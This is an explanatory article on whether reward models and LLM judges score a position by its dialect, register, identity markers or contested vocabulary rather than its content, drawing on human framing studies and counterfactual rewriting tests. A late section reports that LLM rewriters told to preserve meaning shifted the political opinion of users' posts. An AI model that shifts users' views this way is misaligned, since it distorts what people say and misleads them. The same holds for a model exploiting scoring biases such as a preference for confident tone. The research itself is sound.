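# Do preference models reward the dialect of a position rather than its content?

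## Preference models, and the difference between a position and its wording

A preference model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks texts in place of a human judge. Chatbot developers use preference models in training, where the scores determine which replies a chatbot learns to give, and in evaluation, where the scores determine how finished systems rank. The two main kinds are reward models and large language model (LLM) judges. A reward model is a language model that developers have converted to output a number by training it on comparisons between replies. An LLM judge is a general-purpose LLM given written instructions to grade a text or choose between texts.

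Either kind of preference model might give a text a high score because of what it claims or how it is worded. People are known to confuse the two, since dialect and framing sway their judgments, and preference models learn largely from human choices and writing.

### What a reward model computes

A reward model takes a prompt, x, and a reply, y, and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers usually build one by taking an existing language model and adding a small layer that converts its internal state at the last word fragment of the reply into a score. Developers then use the score to train another language model, the policy. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely.

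The training data for the reward model consist of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Human annotators usually supply the labels, though according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) a carefully prompted LLM may do so instead. To get from comparisons to scores, developers borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and makes the chance that one item beats another depend on the difference between their strengths. In the notation of *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), where y+ is the preferred reply and y− the other one, the loss for a single pair is

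loss = −log σ( r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two replies have equal scores, the model gives the preferred reply a 50% chance of winning and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply scores two points higher, its chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the loss by raising the scores of the replies annotators chose and lowering the scores of those they rejected. The adjustment is largest where the model had the order wrong. Because the loss depends only on the difference in scores, adding the same constant to the score of every reply under a prompt changes nothing, so a 3 under one prompt does not mean a better reply than a 2 under another.

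This formula doesn't depend on why the preferred reply won. Suppose annotators tend to choose more accurate replies, and those replies also happen to be more formal. Raising the score for formality then lowers the loss, just as raising it for accuracy does. The post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* starts from this uncertainty and looks inside a reward model for the features that drive its output. No one knows in advance what they are, so curse words might lower the reward and words about weddings might raise it.

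*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further weaknesses of the Bradley-Terry approach, including that it compresses every dimension of quality into one number and cannot record a tie. A low score could therefore mean that the reply was wrong, unclear or merely in an unfamiliar style. Without ties, annotators must pick a winner even when two replies have the same substance. Random picks cancel out over many pairs and leave the scores level, but if annotators regularly choose by wording, the reward model learns that preference from those pairs.

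### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge needs no training on comparisons. It takes instructions in ordinary prose and gives its verdict as text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of judging: pointwise, where the model grades one text at a time; pairwise, where it picks the better of two; and listwise, where it judges a whole list.

The best-known pairwise prompt comes from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots, and Lambert reprints it in full. It instructs the judge to compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and it allows a tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but not their dialect or register.

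Researchers use such judges to run automatic leaderboards, and developers use them to produce the preference labels that people once supplied, largely because models cost less. In *Lecture 7* of the course based on the book, Lambert estimates that a preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels have little noise and more bias. This trade-off is awkward for questions of wording, because collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but not of a consistent bias towards one way of writing.

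### One position in five wordings

Below are five versions of the position that a city should hire more police officers, each supported by the claims that help usually comes late and that nobody does anything about it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | The city should hire more police officers. When somebody around here calls for help, the police usually come late, and nobody does anything about it. |
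| Academic register | The municipality should recruit additional police officers. Requests for assistance from this area typically receive a delayed response, and no remedial action ensues. |
| African American English | The city should hire more police officers. When somebody around here call for help, the police be coming late, and don't nobody do nothing about it. |
| Identity marker | I am a woman. The city should hire more police officers. When somebody around here calls for help, the police usually come late, and nobody does anything about it. |
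| Opponents' vocabulary | The city should invest in community safety by hiring more police officers. When a community member around here calls for help, the police usually come late, and nobody does anything about this inequity. |

The content of a text is the set of propositions it asserts, including the position it takes. Wording is everything that can vary while the content stays the same. All five versions take the same position and give nearly the same grounds for it. We discuss below how much the differences in grounds matter.

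A dialect is a variety of a language tied to a region or a social group. The third version is in African American English (AAE), which linguists also call African American Language or African American Vernacular English. AAE is usually compared with Standard American English (SAE), which some work, such as *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of reward models, calls White Mainstream English. *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a guide from the Online Resources for African American Language (ORAAL) project, treats AAE as a systematic variety with its own rules, richest in the marking of time and repetition, and not as SAE with mistakes. In the example, "be coming" marks a habit, for which SAE needs an adverb. "Don't nobody do nothing" marks the negation at several points and puts the negated verb first. "Call" lacks the -s that SAE requires. The example has more of these features than much real speech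 does, since they are variable and no speaker uses all of them on every occasion, as Sidnell (2002) points out in *Outline of AAVE grammar*.

A register is the style suited to a situation, such as academic, legal or casual. *Language Variation*, a teaching resource from Lancaster University, says that dialect is semi-permanent and helps to tell groups of people apart, whereas everyone changes register many times a day. The same resident could write the plain version to a neighbour and the academic one to a planning journal. Register can also change while the underlying doctrine stays the same. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a language model on moral dilemmas using rewards it generated itself, and its answers moved from exploratory analysis to flat verdicts. The reward favoured words of necessity, such as "must", above all other features of style. Broadly the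 same features shifted under each of the five ethical frameworks the model had to argue from.

An identity marker is a word or phrase that states or signals who the author or user is. Strictly, "I am a woman" is a claim, so the fourth version makes one more claim than the first. But it makes no additional claim about policing, and "the same content" has to mean the same claims about the question at issue.

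Contested terminology is a set of rival names for one thing, used by opposing political sides. *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (Webson, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes such names as sharing a denotation, the people or things they refer to, but differing in connotation. "Estate tax" and "death tax" are another pair. Such terms are often chosen deliberately. Many of the word pairs in the study come from *The New American Lexicon*, a 2006 report by Frank Luntz that used focus groups to prescribe vocabulary favourable to the Republican party line. The fifth police version supports a larger force using "community safety", "invest" and "inequity", which are common words among Americans who want smaller police budgets.

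People who ask whether preference models reward the "dialect" of a position use the word loosely, for all four kinds of wording: dialect proper, register, identity markers and contested terminology. These raise different problems, so it is more useful to use "dialect" in its strict sense from here on.

### When scores should match

Two texts that make the same claims should get the same score, however they are worded. For a reward model, this invariance criterion means that r(x, y) = r(x, y′) whenever y and y′ are replies to the same prompt with the same content, so each reply has an even chance of being preferred. A pairwise LLM judge meets the criterion if it declares a tie or picks each version half the time. Researchers test for invariance with counterfactual rewrites, which are versions of a text altered in one attribute and meant to be the same in all others.

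The case for equal scores is strongest when the score is meant to measure something wording cannot change, such as accuracy. A claim that police respond late is equally accurate in AAE and SAE. A preference model that gives the AAE version a lower accuracy score has made an error, and that error harms people who write in AAE. However, not every difference in scores is an error of this kind.

Clarity is one merit that a judge of helpfulness may fairly reward, since most residents will read the plain version faster than the academic one. In an appendix defending preference training against the charge of being "just style", Lambert argues that style is "intertwined with what the information is". He compares how two versions of one model explain reinforcement learning from human feedback. The information is similar, but the preference-trained version adds headings, numbered points and length,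 which some readers will find helpful and others will find padded. Clarity also depends on the reader. If a judge finds the AAE version hard to follow, the reason may be the judge's unfamiliarity with the dialect, since the sentence is clear to people who speak it.

Some tasks also call for a certain register. The second version suits a user who wants a paragraph for a journal article, but not one who wants something to read out at a residents' meeting. The criterion allows for this because r(x, y) depends on the prompt as well as the reply, so it applies only where the prompt does not favour one style. Many prompts leave the style open, and then it is a judgement call whether a preference for formal prose meets an unstated need or is just a habit.

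Contested terms are the hardest case because the term itself can imply a claim. "Inequity" in the fifth version implies that other areas get better service and that the difference is unfair, neither of which is in the plain version. A judge who scores the two versions differently may be responding to those extra claims. Webson and colleagues trace the difficulty back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who used pairs of sentences with the same truth conditions to argue that meaning includes both what an expression refers to and how it presents that object.

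They also measured how far simple word representations mix denotation and connotation. In word vectors trained on US congressional speeches, they took highly partisan words and looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each. On average, 76% of the neighbours leaned to the same party as the word, and 35% belonged to the same policy topic. These figures are not directly comparable, because there were only two parties but 41 topics. After the researchers trained a second network to keep topic and remove party, the party share fell to 59% and the topic share rose to 53%. The training partly separated denotation from connotation, but much of the mixture remained. Static word vectors are far simpler than a current language model, and the speaker's party is a crude proxy for connotation.

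The other versions also change the content, though less. The habitual "be" reports a recurring pattern, while "usually" in the plain text means more than half of all calls, and no SAE adverb exactly matches the habitual "be". A statement of identity can also be evidence. "I am a woman" has little bearing on response times, but "I am an emergency dispatcher" gives a reader some reason to believe the claim about late arrivals. The criterion is therefore most reliable for dialect and for identity markers with no bearing on the subject. It is less reliable for register, and it holds for contested terms only if someone has checked that the two terms assert the same thing.

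### A weak thesis and a strong one

Two theses about preference models are easy to confuse. The weak thesis is that changing a text's wording while keeping its content fixed shifts its score in a consistent direction. The strong thesis is that a change in wording shifts the score more than a change in content does.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the weak and strong theses. Suppose a reward model gives a plain text in favour of more police a score of 2.0, and an AAE text with the same content 1.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model prefers the plain version about 65% of the time, so the weak thesis is true of this model. Suppose it also gives a plain text arguing for fewer police a score of 0.8. Changing the position lowers the score by 1.2 points, while changing the dialect lowers it by only 0.6. The AAE text still scores higher than the opposing text,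 so the strong thesis is false. If the AAE text had scored 0.2, it would have ranked below the opposing text, even though the model prefers the AAE text's position when both texts are in plain English. Establishing the weak thesis therefore requires only pairs that differ in wording, while the strong thesis also requires pairs that differ in content, scored on the same scale.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) provides some evidence against the most sweeping form of the strong thesis. It tests whether reward models can pick the reply that suits a particular user's stated criteria, and it includes a check for stylistic shortcuts. The correct replies shared more vocabulary with the user's criteria than the incorrect ones did (0.317 against 0.179 on a standard measure of word overlap, for questions about art), and the reward models' preferences held when the researchers paraphrased the replies.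 A model that responded only to surface phrasing would not behave that way. But the better reply can still win after a paraphrase even if both scores shift considerably, so the result is not evidence against the weak thesis. A paraphrase that removes stock phrases is also a much milder change than a switch of dialect.

The strong thesis needs a way to measure the effect of content as well. Almost any effect of wording will look small compared with the difference between a true answer and a dangerous falsehood, and large compared with the difference between two equally good arguments. Political opinions make the comparison harder. Many people would want a preference model to be neutral between hiring more police and hiring fewer, and in a neutral model the position would have close to zero effect on the score. Even a slight preference for academic prose would then outweigh the position, though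 the model had done nothing wrong on the politics. It would be fairer to compare the effect of wording with the effect of something that should change the score, such as whether the facts are right or whether the argument supports its conclusion.

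## Studies of people: how dialect and framing change judgement

Psychologists and survey researchers compared wordings long before preference models existed. They kept a message as constant as they could, changed how someone expressed it, and compared people's judgements of each version. Tests on preference models borrow these designs, and people's biases can reach a reward model through its training labels.

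### One speaker heard twice

The matched-guise technique comes from a 1960 Montreal study of attitudes towards English and French speakers, by the psychologist Wallace Lambert (not the Lambert who wrote the book on human feedback) and his colleagues. Listeners who prefer an English speaker to a French one may simply like his voice, so the team used the same men for both languages. According to the original method, quoted in Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, the researchers translated two and a half minutes of philosophical French prose into English, then recorded four bilingual men reading both versions. Listeners rated the personality behind each voice without knowing that they heard every man twice. Both English-speaking and French-speaking students rated the men more favourably in English, so people can share a low opinion of their own way of speaking.

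The linguist Sharese King and her colleagues used the technique to study alibis. For *Dialect on Trial* (King, Vaughn and Dunbar, 2022), a 32-year-old African American professor from California recorded a two-minute account of his weekend in AAE and again in SAE, with nearly the same wording. In an excerpt in King's 2024 workshop slides, *African American English and the Legal Consequences of Speaking a Stigmatized Variety*, "I went to the grocery store" becomes "I had went to the grocery store" and "around" becomes "'round", but the rest of the written text is identical.

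Each of 116 undergraduates heard one version and knew nothing about the speaker. Whichever version they heard, most thought the professor was a Black man without a college degree. Those who heard AAE were more likely to think so, and they also thought he was more likely to be involved in a gang. Yet the two groups did not differ measurably in how credible or trustworthy they found him. With only about 58 listeners per version, the study could have missed a small difference in credibility, but its results still suggest that a judge may think less of an author and accept the author's claims anyway.

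In *Dialect on Trial*, Dunbar, King and Vaughn (2024) told half of each group of listeners that the recording was an alibi. Listeners judged the speaker to have a worse character and to be more prone to crime when he used African American English. Kurinec and Weaver (2019), in a paper with the same title, compared dialects in a mock court case, where jurors read a summary of ambiguous evidence and heard either a defence witness or the defendant speak. Dialect also influenced these jurors' appraisals.

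Dialect can also affect judgement because listeners misunderstand it. King's slides include a speaker from East Palo Alto who said "I'm fitna be admitted", meaning he was about to be admitted. The transcript had "I'm fit to be admitted". Someone who marks down the transcript is responding to content that the speaker never asserted. An experiment that records only ratings cannot separate this error from prejudice. The same problem arises with language models. Researchers have since adapted the matched-guise design to them, as UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* describes.

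### Equivalence framing

Framing researchers vary how a choice is described, without considering who describes it. The political scientist James Druckman distinguishes two kinds of framing. Equivalence framing uses logically interchangeable descriptions, so a consistent person should choose the same way under each. Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations, and a reasonable person might respond to the difference.

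The classic case of equivalence framing is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Students imagined an outbreak expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to combat it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read the same outcomes described as deaths.

| Description | Certain option | Risky option | Chose the certain option |
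|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the certain option is the same in both rows, but support for it differs by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the certain option attractive. Similarly, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which makes the gamble attractive. People also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which adds to the effect.

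The two descriptions may differ slightly in content, even though they are the textbook example of a pure change in wording. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, so someone who reads it as "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer it.

In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples of participants and replicated the framing effect at roughly half its original size. The effect can also shrink a great deal when people get more information. Druckman found that it shrank when participants learned which political party backed each programme. In later experiments, framing effects often disappeared once people had also seen the opposite frame or discussed the problem with others who had seen it.

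Tversky and Kahneman found a similar result. They asked 150 people to make two choices about money, and 73% picked options that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The options they rejected together gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all chose the better one.

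Seeing both frames helps people notice that they are equivalent, so the format of a test matters, at least for people. A reward model scores each text alone, much as each group in the disease experiment saw a single description, whereas a pairwise LLM judge sees both texts at once. Only tests on models can show whether seeing both helps an LLM judge too.

### Emphasis framing: welfare, crime and moral arguments

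The General Social Survey asks American adults whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since 1984 it has randomly assigned respondents to different names for the same item. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) combined 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 respondents for each comparison. The last column below shows the percentage who answered "too little" under the first name minus the percentage who did so under the second.

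| First name | Second name | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance to the poor | Welfare | 43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | 7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | 6.4 |
| National defense | The military, armaments, and defense | 0.7 |
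| Space exploration program | Space exploration | 0.1 |

The difference for welfare never fell below 38 points in two decades. The differences for defence and space are not statistically significant even in this very large sample, so renaming an issue does not always change opinion.

The 43.7-point difference may partly reflect a difference in meaning, because "welfare" refers to particular government programmes, while "assistance to the poor" could cover almost any help. Smith suggested in the 1980s that "welfare" reminds people of waste and undeserving recipients, and "assistance to the poor" of people in real need. The wording "halting the rising crime rate" includes a claim that crime is rising. It lost some of its advantage after 1994, and Smith thinks one reason may be that crime was falling and more respondents knew it.

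Rasinski (1988), in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, tested whether wording effects are a kind of persuasion, in which case they should be strongest among people with less education or without settled political views. He also found large effects among people with more education and those with settled views. In 1984, 17.9% of college-educated respondents said that the country spent too little on "assistance to big cities", against 51.0% for "solving the problems of big cities". Among respondents who had not finished high school, the figures were 30.0% and 49.3%, a gap of 19.3 points compared with 33.1 for the college-educated.

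Questions about drug policy gave a similar result in 1985. Among conservatives, 43.9% wanted more spending on "drug rehabilitation" and 67.9% wanted more on "dealing with drug addiction". Moderates' answers hardly differed, at 64.0% and 65.5%. Conservatives therefore looked 20 points less supportive than moderates under the first wording but slightly more supportive under the second. Rasinski concluded that even small changes in wording can alter what a question means, so that people answer a different question. If that is right, much of the wording effect comes from a change in content.

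Moral reframing applies emphasis framing to whole arguments. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer kept a political position fixed and changed the moral values used to support it. In a 2013 paper, they found that conservatives were more favourable to environmental protection after reading a message about purity and contamination than after reading one about harm and care. A 2015 paper extended the idea to other issues, finding for example that conservatives were more receptive to same-sex marriage when the argument appealed to patriotism, and that liberals were more receptive to military spending when it appealed to fairness.

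These experiments come close to testing whether a position does better in its opponents' vocabulary, but they also show how hard that is to do. The argument that the army offers poor recruits a fair chance supports the same position as the argument that it keeps the country strong, but it gives a different reason. If a preference model scored the two arguments differently, it might be responding to the quality of the reasons, which would be legitimate. A cleaner test would swap the contested terms and leave the reasons unchanged.

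Emphasis frames often fail as well. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) examined four issue areas in a pilot for the American National Election Studies, and the frames changed the pattern of support in only two. Druckman has also found that a frame has little effect unless people trust its source. The size of a framing effect therefore depends on the issue, the audience and the source, so no single figure from these studies could be used to predict the effect on a model.

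### The people who label and rate text

Unlike jurors and survey respondents, crowdworkers produce training data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined how they label tweets. In a widely used set of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In a second set of about 100,000, its correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. These correlations do not isolate the effect of dialect, since the AAE tweets may also have differed in content, and the first set came from a search for terms listed in a hate speech database.

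The researchers therefore ran an experiment that kept the text the same. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet, a second was also told its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. For AAE tweets, the share of answers saying that the tweet could offend someone was 42.5% in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. Only the instruction about race made a significant difference to whether workers said the tweet offended them personally.

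Information about dialect thus changed the labels, which suggests that some workers had misjudged tweets whose conventions they did not know. But three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the answers. The experiment also cannot show which labels were right.

The effect on a model trained on such labels is clearer. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the first set of tweets. Among tweets that the workers had not called offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The labels were therefore enough to produce a large disparity in a small offence classifier. A reward model has a different task and starts from a far larger model, so its disparity could be smaller or larger.

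Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied raters whose task was closer to preference labelling. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then checked the outputs for errors and could consult Google and Wikipedia. The researchers checked 300 outputs more carefully themselves. The table gives the share of outputs that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

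| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked fewer outputs as wrong than the authors did for every tone, but the gap depended heavily on tone. The authors marked authoritative outputs as wrong at 11 times the crowdworkers' rate, and cautious outputs at less than twice their rate. The crowdworkers also ranked the tones by error rate in the wrong order, finding the most errors in the cautious outputs, where the authors found the fewest.

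The models wrote each output separately, and the cautious ones tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. That explains why the authors' figures differ between rows, but not the gap within each row, where both groups were judging the same kind of text. The exact ratios are uncertain because the authors knew what they were testing and the sample was small, with 300 outputs across five conditions.

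Other raters scored the outputs' overall quality, which had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this correlation alone doesn't prove bias. But given the missed errors as well, a reward model trained on these labels could learn to favour a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues did not train one to test this. They found that Llama 2, which was trained with human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality, but the models differed in too many other ways to identify the cause.

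Recruiting raters who speak AAE may not remove the bias against it. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three language models translate the chatbot's turns in 100 user-chatbot dialogues, on subjects such as healthcare and shopping, into light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who grew up around AAE and used it frequently rated the results. They gave the SAE version the best average score on every characteristic, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and suitability to the chatbot's role. Ratings generally fell as the AAE became heavier.

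This resembles the Montreal result, in which French speakers rated the English guises higher, but the students may have been objecting to poor imitations. The heavy versions respelled words to suggest pronunciation more than three times per turn on average, and they preserved the original meaning less well. The researchers had asked the models for the speech of a middle-aged woman, but raters commented that most of the models sounded like a young man. Expectations may also matter, since people are used to technology that communicates in SAE.

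A preference model that scored AAE replies below SAE ones would therefore match these twelve raters' preferences about what a chatbot should write. But the students judged only a machine's use of their dialect, not people who speak it, so their ratings don't justify marking down a person who writes in AAE or treating a claim as less accurate because of its dialect.

Finch and colleagues also tested spoken chatbots, with eight raters. An African American voice reading the SAE text did better than a standard American voice reading the same text. Adding light AAE to the African American voice raised its ratings for warmth, similarity to the rater and willingness to engage. Raters who disliked written AAE therefore responded well to some of it in speech. The matched-guise studies all used recordings, which combine accent and grammar, while most preference models receive only text. The effect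 of written AAE on these models' scores could differ in size or even direction from the effect of the recorded alibi on listeners.

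## How a counterfactual rewriting test works

King and her colleagues had to play each version of the alibi to a different group of students, because hearing one version would have affected how a student judged the other. A reward model scores each text independently, so a researcher can give it both versions and subtract one score from the other. Producing the second version is harder, because it has to differ from the first in only one attribute. A large test needs thousands of pairs, so researchers usually have another language model do the rewriting.

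### Why average scores mislead

A cheaper test would skip the rewriting, sort existing replies by whether they have the attribute, and compare averages:

naive estimate = (average score of texts with the attribute) − (average score of texts without it)

Suppose a reward model's scores do not depend on dialect, but an insult lowers the score by one point. If 30% of the AAE texts in a sample contain an insult and 10% of the SAE texts do, the AAE texts will average 0.2 points less. Comparing the averages would then suggest a penalty for AAE that does not exist. The imbalance in insults might come entirely from the collection method, such as searching for terms in a hate speech database. A larger sample from the same source would only measure the misleading difference more precisely.

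Adding more judges does not solve the problem either. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove this for a simple model of a panel of LLM judges, in which every score mixes the quality of a text with a surface trait such as length. If quality and the trait vary independently and by the same amount, the scores are statistically the same whichever of the two is called quality, so no number of scores can show which one the judges agree about. Rewriting supplies the missing information. If a rewrite changes the trait but not the quality, subtracting the original's score from the rewrite's cancels out quality and leaves only the response to the trait and some noise.

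### The average treatment effect

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, state what such a test should measure in the language of causal inference. They treat the attribute as a treatment that a text either receives or does not, and define the average treatment effect as

ATE = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

Here X is the prompt, Y(1) is the reply with the attribute, Y(0) is the same reply without it, R is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and replies. The two replies match in everything else, including topic, tone and length. A dataset contains only one of them, so the researcher has to construct the other.

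Two narrower averages are often more useful. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only texts that originally had the attribute, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers only those that lacked it. For dialect, the ATT is the average effect of AAE on texts that people wrote in AAE, and the ATU is the average effect that converting SAE texts to AAE would have. The two can differ because people who write in AAE may write about other subjects or in other settings. A test that translates SAE sentences into AAE by rule estimates the ATU, although most concern about dialect bias is about the ATT.

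### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues found that these effects can't be estimated simply by having an LLM rewrite each text and comparing the rewrite with the original, because LLMs also tidy up the text. They demonstrated this by changing whether film reviews start with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. One review went as follows.

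| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It wsa great to see smoe of | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Great to see some of | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | It was great to see some of | Yes | −5.6 |

The typos in the original lower its score by two points, and GPT-4o corrected them in the rewrite without being asked. Comparing these two texts therefore makes an initial vowel appear to lower the score by two points. Comparing the last two rows gives the correct effect, zero, because both texts have been through GPT-4o and neither has typos.

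This is the whole idea of RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. The rewriter switches the attribute, then switches it back, and the researcher discards the original and compares the two rewrites. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it, and let n1 and n0 be the numbers of original texts with and without it. The estimators are

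ATT estimate = average, over texts that had the attribute, of R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

ATU estimate = average, over texts that lacked it, of R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

ATE estimate = (n1 × ATT estimate + n0 × ATU estimate) / (n1 + n0)

Reber and colleagues prove that these estimates are right on average, and that their error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, under two main assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o can correct typos at any rate, as long as the rate is the same when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The second is that the unintended changes affect the score independently of the attribute, so correcting a typo changes the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the attribute. Under both assumptions, the errors add the same expected amount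 to the scores of the two rewrites, and the subtraction removes it.

The first assumption also implies that errors do not build up with repeated rewriting. If each rewrite made a text a little blander and lowered its score a little, the text rewritten twice would be at a disadvantage. That text has the attribute in the ATT and lacks it in the ATU, so the two estimates would err in opposite directions. These errors would roughly cancel in the ATE if the sample had equal numbers of each kind of text, but not if the study started from only one kind.

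In the vowel experiment, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while RATE's stayed near zero. They then replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on length, and ran it on about 9,000 reviews. They changed the mix in steps until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate of the effect of length changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate changed slightly, and RATE's did not change. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness, which should be positive, on 5,148 replies. The naive estimate rose as helpful replies became more complex, while RATE's stayed nearly constant.

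For reward models in actual use, naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

However, the first assumption was easy to meet in these tests. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whichever way it is rewriting, so that error was bound to cancel. With dialect, the errors may not cancel. A rewriter that produces SAE will probably correct the spelling, whereas one that produces AAE may make it less standard, as the models in Finch and colleagues' study did when they respelled words to suggest pronunciation. RATE would then count the effect of odd spelling as an effect of AAE grammar.

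### Rewriters with a political lean

The same weakness is more serious for political texts, because LLMs change the politics of what they rewrite even when the task is not political. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), nine LLMs edited people's social media posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the voice and meaning. The researchers scored the opinion in each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing. One model, Gemma 3 12B, shifted opinion towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted opinion towards "against". The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of this may be a general pull towards approval rather than a party lean. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports a more partisan shift. After LLMs rewrote people's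 texts, with prompts such as a request to fix the grammar, classifiers labelled the writers as Democrats more often, even when they were Republicans (d = 1.35, a very large effect).

A lean of this kind does not break RATE by itself. If the rewriter moved every text the same distance to the left, both rewrites in a pair would carry the shift and it would cancel. The first assumption fails if the distance depends on the direction. A rewriter that is turning "illegal immigrants" into "undocumented migrants" might add a sympathetic clause, and on the way back it might soften the argument because it avoids sounding harsh. The estimate would then be

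RATE estimate = true effect + (average effect of errors when adding the attribute − average effect of errors when removing it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the progressive term has no effect on the score, but the sympathetic clause raises it by 0.2 points and the softening lowers it by 0.1. RATE's estimate of the progressive term's effect would then be 0.3 points, and collecting more pairs would not correct the error. Neither of the two studies converted texts from one side's vocabulary to the other's, so the size of this error in practice is unknown.

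Removing a trait from a reply can be harder than adding one, though the direct evidence for this comes from ordinary stylistic traits. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini add a trait to one reply or remove it from another, then grade how cleanly each edit was made on a scale from 1 to 10. Additions averaged 9.38 and removals 7.97. A second grader, GPT-4.1-mini, gave additions 9.44 and removals 8.43. The gap nearly closed when an LLM first checked that the trait distinguished the two replies and marked the exact words to change. With that step, the first grader gave additions 9.60 and removals 9.32. The sample was only 50 pairs, and both graders were LLMs from the same developer as the rewriter.

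The instructions can also be lopsided. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to test preference models on five features, including length and jargon. For length, they gave GPT-4o symmetrical instructions to make a reply longer or shorter and change nothing else. To add jargon, they asked for technical terminology suited to experts, but to remove it, they asked for simple language that a non-expert could easily understand. A reply that goes through both rewrites may end up simpler than the original, so the comparison may cover more than jargon.

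Repeating the test with a different rewriter is a partial safeguard. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), a study of political bias in LLMs, used political statements that GPT-4 had reformulated. The researchers then had Llama 3.1 405B produce a second set, vetted it by hand and ran the test again. The results changed little for most models. Measured bias on the reworded statements differed by 0.005 for GPT-4 but by about 0.15 for two Falcon models. Agreement between rewriters is only moderately reassuring, because two rewriters that share a lean will introduce similar errors. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that LLMs from different families shift opinions in largely similar ways.

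### Skew and miscalibration

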